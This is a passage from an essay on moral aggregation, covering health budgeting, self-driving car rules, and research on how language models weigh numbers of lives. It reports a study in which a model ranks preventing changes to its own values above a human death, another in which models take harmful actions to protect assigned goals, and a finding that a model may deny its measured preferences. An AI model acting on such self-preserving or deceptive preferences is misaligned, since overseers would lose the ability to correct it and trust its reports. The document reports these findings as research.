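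If all eleven claims were exactly equal, the surgeon could use Kamm's balancing or Scanlon's tie-break to save the ten without adding their claims together. But the ten would survive with a slight limp, which makes each of their claims slightly weaker than Nora's, so neither method applies. It is hard to believe that ten people should die because of that difference.

Leximin gives the right answer here because saving the ten leaves only one person at the lowest level, death, instead of ten. But if Nora's death would be more painful than the others', she would be the worst off, and leximin would require saving her instead.

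Taurek's argument about the ship on the volcanic island also supports saving the ten. If none of the eleven knows beforehand what injury she will have, that policy gives each a ten in eleven chance of surviving, while the strongest-claim rule gives each a one in eleven chance. This is a good reason for a town to agree on triage rules in advance, but it won't satisfy people who already know they belong to the smaller group, such as patients with a rare disease that is very expensive to treat.

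### Oregon's ranking

Adding up benefits can also lead to bad decisions. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, or how much benefit each dollar would buy, and recommended that Medicaid put tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis.

Invented prices show how this can happen. Suppose a cap costs $40 and an operation for appendicitis costs $6,000, so one operation costs as much as 150 caps. If a cap has a strength of 0.7 and the operation has a strength of 100, the small benefits of the 150 caps add up to 105, and the caps rank above the operation. Under limited aggregation with a cutoff of one-tenth, we would exclude the caps and pay for the operation.

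The officials were right to care how many people the money would help. In a choice between treatments for two fatal illnesses, they should have asked which would save more lives. Their mistake was to let minor dental benefits count against a death. Limited aggregation allows the first comparison and rules out the second, so it does better across these two cases than either full aggregation or the strongest-claim rule.

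Belonging to a large group can even be a disadvantage. Officials increasingly consider a treatment's total cost (its "budget impact") as well as its cost-effectiveness. Suppose a drug costs $1,000 per patient. If a hundred people need it, officials can find the $100,000 by cutting the least useful treatment they fund. If ten million people need it, they have to find $10 billion, which may mean cutting treatments that do much more good. *On the ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a dispute about whether considering budget impact is "numerical discrimination" against patients with common conditions. Defenders say officials need to know the total cost to estimate what they would have to give up. This seems right, because paying for the new drug means other patients lose their treatment.

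### Budgets that officials can divide

Tomlin points out that health officials can often divide a budget and treat some patients with each condition, rather than choose between two fixed groups. He argues that limited aggregation, as its defenders usually state it, doesn't apply to many of these decisions.

The difficulty comes from the second step of Voorhoeve's rule, under which claims compete only if the agent can't satisfy them together. Suppose 500 people have appendicitis, 50,000 need a tooth cap, and officials have $1 million to spend at the invented prices above. They could pay for any one operation and any one cap. So if we compare claims two at a time, none compete, although the money covers only a fifth of the cost of treating everyone.

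If no claim competes with a stronger one, nothing makes the caps irrelevant. The officials would then add up everything and buy 25,000 caps (17,500 points) rather than 166 operations (16,600 points), and all 500 people with appendicitis would die.

An obvious fix is to treat every $6,000 as a separate choice between one operation and 150 caps. The officials would then buy 166 operations and spend the remaining $4,000 on 100 caps. This is a much better result, but it depends on dividing the budget into amounts of $6,000. If they divided it into amounts of $40, no choice would be between a cap and an operation. Tomlin thinks the obvious ways of extending the rule to health budgets either give counterintuitive results or raise more questions than they answer.

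The strongest-claim rule is easier to apply to a budget, but it can require letting many people die to treat one. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that some gene therapies cost more than $2 million a dose. At the invented price, that would pay for 333 appendicitis operations. If the patient who needs the gene therapy has even a slightly stronger claim than anyone with appendicitis, the rule requires officials to buy the dose and let the 333 die.

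### Testing language models on triage

Researchers now test whether language models can make such decisions. Kirch and colleagues built an early benchmark from 87 patient descriptions in training materials for START and a related method for children. They told six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, that a bomb had exploded at a football stadium, and asked them to put each patient in one of the four categories. They worded the categories in three ways and combined each wording with five kinds of prompt. In one they added nothing, in another they told the model to follow moral duties, in a third they told it to maximize overall well-being, and in the last two they tried to make it put profit or low costs ahead of patients.

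All the models except Mistral, the smallest open-source one, consistently did better than random guessing. Moral instructions didn't help, and in several models they made the answers worse. Telling GPT-4 to maximize well-being cut its odds of a correct answer by about 60%, and telling it to follow duties cut them by about half. START is designed to save as many lives as possible, but it uses fixed categories, and a model that reasons about the greater good may apply them less carefully.

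Kirch and colleagues also recorded whether a wrong answer gave the patient too many resources ("overcaring") or too few ("undercaring"). The commercial models' mistakes were mostly overcaring, while the open-source models' were mostly undercaring. The researchers consider undercaring arguably worse because it neglects someone in need, which is true if we look at one patient at a time. But in a real disaster, a medic who gives one patient too much may leave several others with too little, and a test that describes patients separately can't measure this.

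*Syn-STARTS* (2025) offers a way to generate START cases so that researchers can run such tests at larger scale. Other recent studies concern ordinary medical triage, which assesses how soon an individual patient needs care. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared ratings by ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses with a physician's ratings of 1,505 patients on a five-level scale. ChatGPT was wrong by two or more levels for 0.7% of patients, the nurses for 1.8%, and Grok for 5.0%. Grok also rated 36% of patients as more urgent than the physician did.

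Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports these results from 150 answers by each model to questions about breathing problems, 50 of them about high-risk patients:

| Model | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Not urgent enough, high-risk patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
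| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

All three models underestimated urgency more often in high-risk cases, where delay is most dangerous. In *ELICITED* (2026), which tests triage through conversations based on health records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they rated an emergency as non-urgent. But not every model did, so a doctor checking a model's work can't rely on its reported confidence to find these mistakes.

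These are mistakes in judging how ill one person is. None of the tests requires a model to choose between one patient and ten, so they provide little evidence about whether it would ignore numbers.

### Equal shares

Studies of allocation come closer to that question. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that served different values, such as a patient's benefit and fairness to others. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed them.

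All eleven models favoured justice over benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, and respecting the patient's choice. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four aims: helping the people in greatest need, correcting disadvantages, distributing resources equally, and maximizing the total benefit. The models overwhelmingly favoured equal distribution over helping those in greatest need.

Equal distribution can ignore both how many people a treatment would save and how much each of them stands to lose. If two children each need a $2 million dose and a hospital has only $2 million, giving each child half the money treats neither, while tossing a coin for the dose would save one. The study had models choose between two prepared actions, so it doesn't show that any of them would waste money like this, but it suggests that they gave too little weight to how ill the patients were.

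The models' choices also depended on which decision-maker the prompt named. They favoured justice when it was a committee, the patient's benefit when it was a clinician, and the patient's own choice when it was the patient. Some of this is reasonable, since a committee has duties to people whom a patient's doctor never meets. But a hospital could get a different recommendation for a patient in the same condition by naming a different decision-maker.

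Other tests have found models that give up equality for a higher total. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models distribute resources and scored the results for fairness and efficiency (return on investment). When DeepSeek-V3 had to give very short answers, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. So the evidence doesn't show that language models generally refuse to add up benefits or generally insist on it.

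There seems to be no documented case of a deployed system that caused deaths because it ignored numbers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of published studies, found no reports of serious adverse events attributable to AI triage. This is only mildly reassuring because tools in primary care advise individual patients and don't divide a hospital's resources among them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) tests how models allocate a shared resource, but its cases are hypothetical and its ethics statement declines to endorse using the models for real medical decisions.

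### Programming a car before the crash

Makers of self-driving cars have to decide in advance what their software will do in an unavoidable accident. In 2017, a German government commission published twenty rules for them. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which had ruled on hijacked airliners, chaired the commission. The commission's report later became the basis of a German law on autonomous driving.

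The ninth rule in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) has four parts:

- Software may not distinguish between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not "offset victims against one another".
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- The people who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who are not involved.

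The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a car that steers towards fewer people appears to trade some victims for others. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member of the commission says it debated this at length. He distinguishes the car from the hijacked airliner because the airliner's passengers are real people we can identify, while a programmer who writes a general rule to reduce casualties doesn't know who the victims will be.

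This is an ex ante justification. If each road user is as likely to be in the larger group as anyone else, a rule that reduces injuries improves everyone's prospects. But when the software runs, the car's sensors may detect three people ahead and one to the side, and steering towards the one harms a particular person. Norcross would say it makes no difference whether we choose the victim before or after we adopt the rule. Frick's test may still allow the programming, because once the car is on the road nobody makes a further decision that has to be justified to that person. That result is uncomfortable, though, because it makes a harmful choice acceptable by leaving it to a machine.

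The fourth part protects people who don't share equally in the benefits. If cars may swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement to save their passengers, she faces a new danger, and the passengers may not sacrifice her however many of them there are. The commission therefore allowed numbers to count in a limited way, but added something like a constraint against harming.

It didn't explain how to compare injuries of different severity. A programmer who minimized the number of people injured would have the car kill one person rather than break two people's arms. To avoid this, the programmer would have to decide how bad each injury is and how many broken arms, if any, can outweigh a death.

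In its eighth rule, the commission says that genuine choices between lives depend too much on the situation for programmers, or anyone else, to standardize them in advance. It adds that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but isn't necessarily to blame. A court can excuse a driver who had to decide in a moment, but would find it much harder to excuse a company that made the same choice years earlier.

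### A few deaths or everyone's

The numbers matter most when everyone's life is at stake. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, asks what would happen if engineers gave a powerful AI system a moral theory that doesn't add up harms. He assumes that they could make the system follow whichever principles they chose. A system is safe, in his sense, if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and he concentrates on extinction and similar catastrophes. The argument runs:

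1. A safe system must be very unlikely to choose human extinction over a smaller disaster.
2. On a non-aggregative view like Taurek's, a million deaths are no greater a harm than one, and there is no more reason to prevent them.
3. A system with this view therefore needs another way to choose between saving a few people and saving many. It could save the many to acknowledge the importance of each extra person, toss a coin weighted by numbers, toss a fair coin, or save anyone it likes.
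4. The two coins and the free choice are too dangerous. If the options are extinction and the loss of half the population, even the weighted coin leads to extinction one time in three.
5. Saving the many works when everyone stands to lose the same thing, but it doesn't tell the system how to weigh human lives against other goals.
6. So a non-aggregative view doesn't make the system safe.

For the fifth step, D'Alessandro considers a version of the view that requires an agent to want each stranger's survival equally and to achieve as many of these aims as possible. Such an agent would save a billion people rather than ten. But it could also have a goal that is incompatible with human life, and care more about that goal than about anyone's survival.

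The best reply is that the example in the fourth step involves no real conflict between people. If everyone dies, the half who would have died anyway gain nothing. The system can save the other half without making anyone worse off, so it has no reason to toss a coin. Even Taurek agrees that a rescuer who is going to save one person should save a second if this leaves nobody else worse off. A numbers sceptic needs a coin only when each option would save someone who would die under the other.

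This reply doesn't work when extinction is only a risk, which makes such a case a better example for D'Alessandro than his own. Suppose a system can either rescue ten people who will otherwise certainly die or remove a 1% risk that everyone will die. Rescue would lower each of the ten's risk of death from 100% to 1%, so each has a claim of 99. Removing the extinction risk would lower the risk for each of the other eight billion people by only one percentage point, so each of them has a claim of 1. Removing it would save about 80 million lives on average, but the strongest-claim rule requires the system to rescue the ten, and Taurek's view permits it to.

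The fifth step is less damaging than it looks, because full aggregation doesn't guarantee safety either. D'Alessandro mentions Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a machine converts all human matter into "hedonium", a substance that maximizes pleasure. A system that added up all pleasure might allow this, but one that compared claims one at a time would not, as long as only people who already exist have claims.

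D'Alessandro argues that if engineers added an absolute ban on killing, it would need a threshold of risk, with the usual problems, and would give the system no way to choose between two forbidden acts. A system forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction has to treat extinction as worse, and a simple ban on killing doesn't help it do so.

The main argument does not apply to views that count equal harms. In a footnote, D'Alessandro exempts partial aggregation, his name for limited aggregation, because it adds up harms of the same kind and therefore treats extinction as worse than one death. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to full aggregation, or to Kamm's balancing and Scanlon's tie-break when claims are equally strong. D'Alessandro warns that limited aggregation is only part of a moral theory, so a system that uses it could still be dangerous because of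 its other principles. For example, a strong aversion to causing harm might lead it to conclude that people should stop having children.

Limited aggregation also handles the 1% risk correctly only on the ex post reading, which decides which claims count before multiplying by the probability. The eight billion people's claims then total 8 billion points, against 990 for the ten. On the ex ante reading, which multiplies first, each of the eight billion has a claim of 1, which is too weak to count against a claim of 99, so the system would rescue the ten and leave everyone else at risk.

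## Whether language models count lives in moral dilemmas

To find out whether a language model gives any weight to the number of people affected, researchers have to make it choose between a larger and a smaller group. Triage tests mostly don't do this, because the model only judges how ill one patient is. Several researchers have used dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid a crash. These come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom the car should spare. In nearly all of this research, the models only answer questions, and their answers may differ from what they would do if they controlled a car or a budget.

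### Larger and smaller groups

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put between 5,000 and 50,000 of these dilemmas to each of 52 models. They gave every dilemma two outcomes and randomly varied nine features, including how many would die, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

To separate the effect of numbers from the rest, they used a measure called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It gives the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes and the others vary at random. For numbers, it is

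AMCE = P(spare the larger group) − P(spare the smaller group)

If a model spares the larger group with probability p, it spares the smaller one with probability 1 − p, so the AMCE is 2p − 1. A model that always spared the larger group would score 1, one that spared each group equally often would score 0, and one that favoured the smaller group would score below 0.

| Who chose | AMCE for numbers | How often they spared the larger group |
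|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | About 1.0 | Nearly always |
| GPT-4 | Over 0.9 | Over 95% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| Human participants | 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% to 85% |
| Gemini versions | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |

Most of these models clearly didn't answer as Taurek would. But everyone in danger stands to lose their life, so full aggregation, limited aggregation and Kamm's balancing would all give a score of 1. So the experiment can distinguish numbers scepticism from these three views, but not the three from one another. A model could also score 1 by choosing the larger group regardless of how much larger it was.

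The models' choices also depended on factors other than the number of lives at stake. GPT-4 favored sparing women over men more strongly than people did, with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.4 compared with 0.1. The German ethics commission would forbid a self-driving car to consider sex at all.

A newer study by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. It compares each model's nine AMCE values with the human ones:

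D = √ Σ (aₖ − hₖ)², over the nine features k

Here aₖ is the model's value for a feature, hₖ is the human value, and D is the model's distance from human preferences. D falls roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so D is about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, especially the smaller ones. However, size explains only about half of the variation in D, and Takemoto relied on estimates of size for the proprietary models.

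This doesn't mean that larger models give more weight to the number of lives. D combines all nine features, and a model that always saves the larger group would match people more closely if it saved that group less often. Moral Machine participants also favoured people of high social status, so matching them more closely isn't necessarily better.

### Ratios and pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost to see whether the size of the difference matters. It used nine dilemmas in which acting would save one group and sacrifice another, with seven ratios from 1:10 (one saved for ten sacrificed) to 10:1. An agent that followed full aggregation without a constraint against harming would always act when this saved more people than it sacrificed, and never when it saved fewer.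 An agent with an absolute constraint against harming would refuse at every ratio.

Six models that can process images received each dilemma in three formats. The first was a short text, and the second was a picture in the style of a video game with the dilemma written on it. In the third, the model described the picture and copied out its text, then decided from its own description.

With text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed rose. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1. With pictures, the ratio often had less effect, and LLaMA acted between 30% and 35% of the time at every ratio. Compared with text, pictures made it about three times as likely to sacrifice ten people to save one, and much less likely to sacrifice one to save ten. LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed even more. It acted about 10% of the time with text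 and nearly always with pictures, regardless of how many people would die.

The models could read the text in the pictures almost perfectly, and when they decided from their own descriptions, they chose much as they did from the short text, so missing information doesn't explain the change. Yang and colleagues compare it to the way people's fast intuitions can override slower reasoning, but this is only an analogy, since the experiment measured choices rather than the processes behind them. Qwen3-VL-32B was steadier than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests that larger models may be less affected. Still, a model that responds sensibly to numbers in written dilemmas might not do so when the same people appear on camera.

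### Levers, footbridges and surgeons

Choosing which of two groups a car hits doesn't use anyone as a means. Other experiments test whether models would kill one person to save several, and the models often show the pattern that makes Thomson's trolley problem hard to explain. In *CORDA* (2026), all ten models tested pulled a lever in over 90% of runs, killing one person to save five. But in the transplant case, most of them let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person. In medical cases, the models frequently ignored instructions to minimize total harm when that meant directly harming somebody.

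*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast between the lever case and the footbridge case, in which one must push a person to his death to stop the trolley. The eight models agreed most when a case strongly cued a numerical answer. The study attributes the contrast to what models have learned about how people describe such acts, since a model has no body and cannot physically recoil from pushing someone. All the famous cases call for caution, because a model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of them.

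In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked about principles instead. They had 15 models rate the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements concern instrumental harm, for example whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more are saved overall. The other five concern impartial beneficence, or promoting everyone's good equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. The researchers put each statement to every model ten times in six wordings, some of which reversed the scale, and averaged the ratings.

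| Who answered | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people (282 participants) | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Yi-6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Eleven models gave consistent answers about instrumental harm, and ten of them accepted it less than lay people did. Fourteen models gave consistent answers about impartial beneficence, and eleven of them supported it more than lay people did on average, but the larger models generally supported it less. Results were similar when nine of the models responded to 90 new statements.

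Marraffini and colleagues think this combination doesn't match any established moral theory. But it seems compatible with the familiar view that we should do a great deal of good for strangers while respecting a constraint against harming. Supporting impartial beneficence also doesn't commit anyone to adding up benefits. For example, a follower of the strongest-claim rule could accept the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could greatly help others.

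### How much depends on the question

Some apparent differences between models come from the wording of the prompt. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, and reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, endorsed sacrificing one person for five more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt, collecting 100 answers from each model to each version.

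The original prompt mentions the trolley problem by name and asks, "Should I pull the lever?" Another version describes the situation in full. The table gives the percentage of answers that endorsed the sacrifice:

| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
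| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o's 14% doesn't mean that it opposed pulling the lever, because 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, rather than for advice, 99% of its answers were yes. He therefore finds no evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian about the lever.

The footbridge results are less clear. The reasoning models endorsed pushing much more often when the prompt described the case, but o3-mini had refused to answer the original prompt 86% of the time, so we can't tell what it would have answered if it hadn't refused. When asked whether pushing is permissible, GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length, said it was in 92% of its answers. But it also answered yes about the lever when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its answers may not reflect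 any view about killing.

A model's answers can also vary by date. Given the same prompt, the same version of GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its safety filters. Himmelreich concludes that a single prompt on a single day can't reliably measure a model's moral views, though the study tested only OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

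Changing the facts of a case can also affect models more than it affects people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the two across 20 scenarios. In one, about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm, changing the consequences shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' answers. The paper calls such behaviour "hyper-utilitarian" and finds it mainly in larger proprietary models.

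Models may also answer differently after talking to one another. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first worked alone, then discussed the dilemmas over six rounds with one or two copies of itself. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by pulling a lever.

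Earlier research found that groups of people shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models instead became less sensitive to moral norms, while others became more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker. So discussion can weaken a constraint against harming without changing how a model weighs the number of lives at stake, and a developer who tested each agent alone would miss this.

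### Exchange rates between lives

The lever and footbridge cases each involve a fixed number of people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how a model's valuation changes with the number of people. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and each model had to answer A or B to show which outcome it would prefer.

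They then assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

P(choose x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time, and as the gap grows, its choice becomes nearly certain. For things that come in quantities, such as lives in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve:

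U(N) = a ln N + b

Since ln 1 = 0, b is the value of a single unit, and a determines how fast the value rises with more. To find an exchange rate, we set two curves equal and solve for the quantity M of the second good that is worth as much as N of the first:

M = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a₂) × N^(a₁/a₂)

On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

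Full aggregation gives a straight line, because each additional death prevented adds the same amount. A logarithmic curve departs from this because it rises by the same amount with each *doubling*, so saving two people rather than one is as great an improvement as saving two million rather than one million.

Even so, the curve has no ceiling, so enough small benefits will outweigh a death. Mazeika and colleagues didn't publish a curve for headaches, but invented numbers can illustrate the point. Suppose that saving one life has a utility of 5 and that curing N headaches has a utility of 0.5 ln N − 2. The headaches win once

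N > e^((5 + 2)/0.5) = e^14, or about 1.2 million.

If a is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the number rises to e^70, about 2.5 × 10^30, which is far more than the number of people alive. A model with this curve would save the life in any situation it could face, but only because the curve is so shallow. Guaranteeing that it saves the life against any number of headaches would require a curve with a ceiling, or a rule that excludes headaches when someone is dying.

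Shallow curves also make the exchange rates look more dramatic. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope and their values for one life differ by 0.23. If the slope a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.3 in the other. If a is 0.1, it is worth ten. So a rate of ten to one might reflect a strong bias, or a slight bias in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives.

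Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the bias exists. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. This doesn't entirely refute the original result, because a bias too weak to appear when there is a neutral option might still decide forced choices. But it is a good reason not to say that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

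The task a model is working on also affects how it ranks lives. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, and rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. With no context, it didn't do this for any region.

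Averages can hide this kind of inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that four out of five models seemed to rank moral principles consistently once the researchers averaged the models' choices over levels of severity and orders of presentation, but concludes that the averaging produced this apparent consistency. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, although they found that larger models' preferences contained fewer cycles.

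### Many small harms against one grave one

None of these experiments shows whether a model follows limited aggregation. To test that, researchers would have to set one grave harm against a growing number of trivial ones, and no one seems to have published such a test on language models.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) is probably the closest study to a test of aggregation in language models. In it, models compare harms that range from a ten-minute delay in non-urgent help for one person to a hundred deaths. But the amount of each harm is fixed, so the study doesn't measure how a model's choice changes as the number of delays grows.

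A suitable test could use three comparisons and raise N from one to ten billion. The rules predict different results:

| Rule | One death or N paralyses | One death or N headaches | One mild ankle sprain or N headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Switches to the many | Switches to the many | Switches to the many |
| Limited aggregation | Switches to the many | Always prevents the death | Switches to the many |
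| Strongest-claim rule | Always prevents the death | Always prevents the death | Always prevents the sprain |
| Numbers scepticism | N makes no difference | N makes no difference | N makes no difference |

The sprain is necessary to distinguish a model that follows limited aggregation from one that gives headaches no weight. Both would prevent the death every time, but only the model that follows limited aggregation would switch to preventing the headaches in the last column.

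No experiment can try every number, and a model with a very shallow logarithmic curve might prevent the death at every N the researchers tried. Voorhoeve's example of one fatal illness, 10,000 considerable impairments and several billion slight ones could help distinguish such a model from one that limits aggregation, because on his version of limited aggregation the pairwise choices form a cycle. No curve that gives each outcome a single value can produce this cycle.

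For the same reason, the method in *Utility Engineering* would be a poor way to look for limited aggregation. It gives each outcome a single average utility, so it would treat the cycle of preferences as noise. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples for the largest models, but they hadn't designed those triples to set trivial harms against grave ones.

Researchers could also test how models treat small risks of death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a theoretical work, discusses Norcross's argument about headaches and tiny risks of death. It suggests that people treat a tiny risk as zero when it comes from something familiar, such as driving, but exaggerate it when it comes from poisonous gas. A test on models would therefore need to describe the same risk in several ways. It should also offer a neutral option, record refusals separately, and include versions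 in which the agent has to kill someone rather than leave them unaided.

All of this would still measure only a model's answers. In *Utility Engineering*, even the largest models gave the answer with the highest measured utility in only a little over 60% of open-ended questions, so forced choices don't reliably predict what a model will write, let alone what it will do. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* tests both one-word answers and actions taken through software tools, although the situations are fictional.

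The headache test could do the same by giving an agent a simulated health budget and having it choose between the tooth caps and appendicitis operations of the Oregon example. The researchers would also have to vary how much the agent can spend at a time, since dividing the budget differently can change which treatments compete for the same money.
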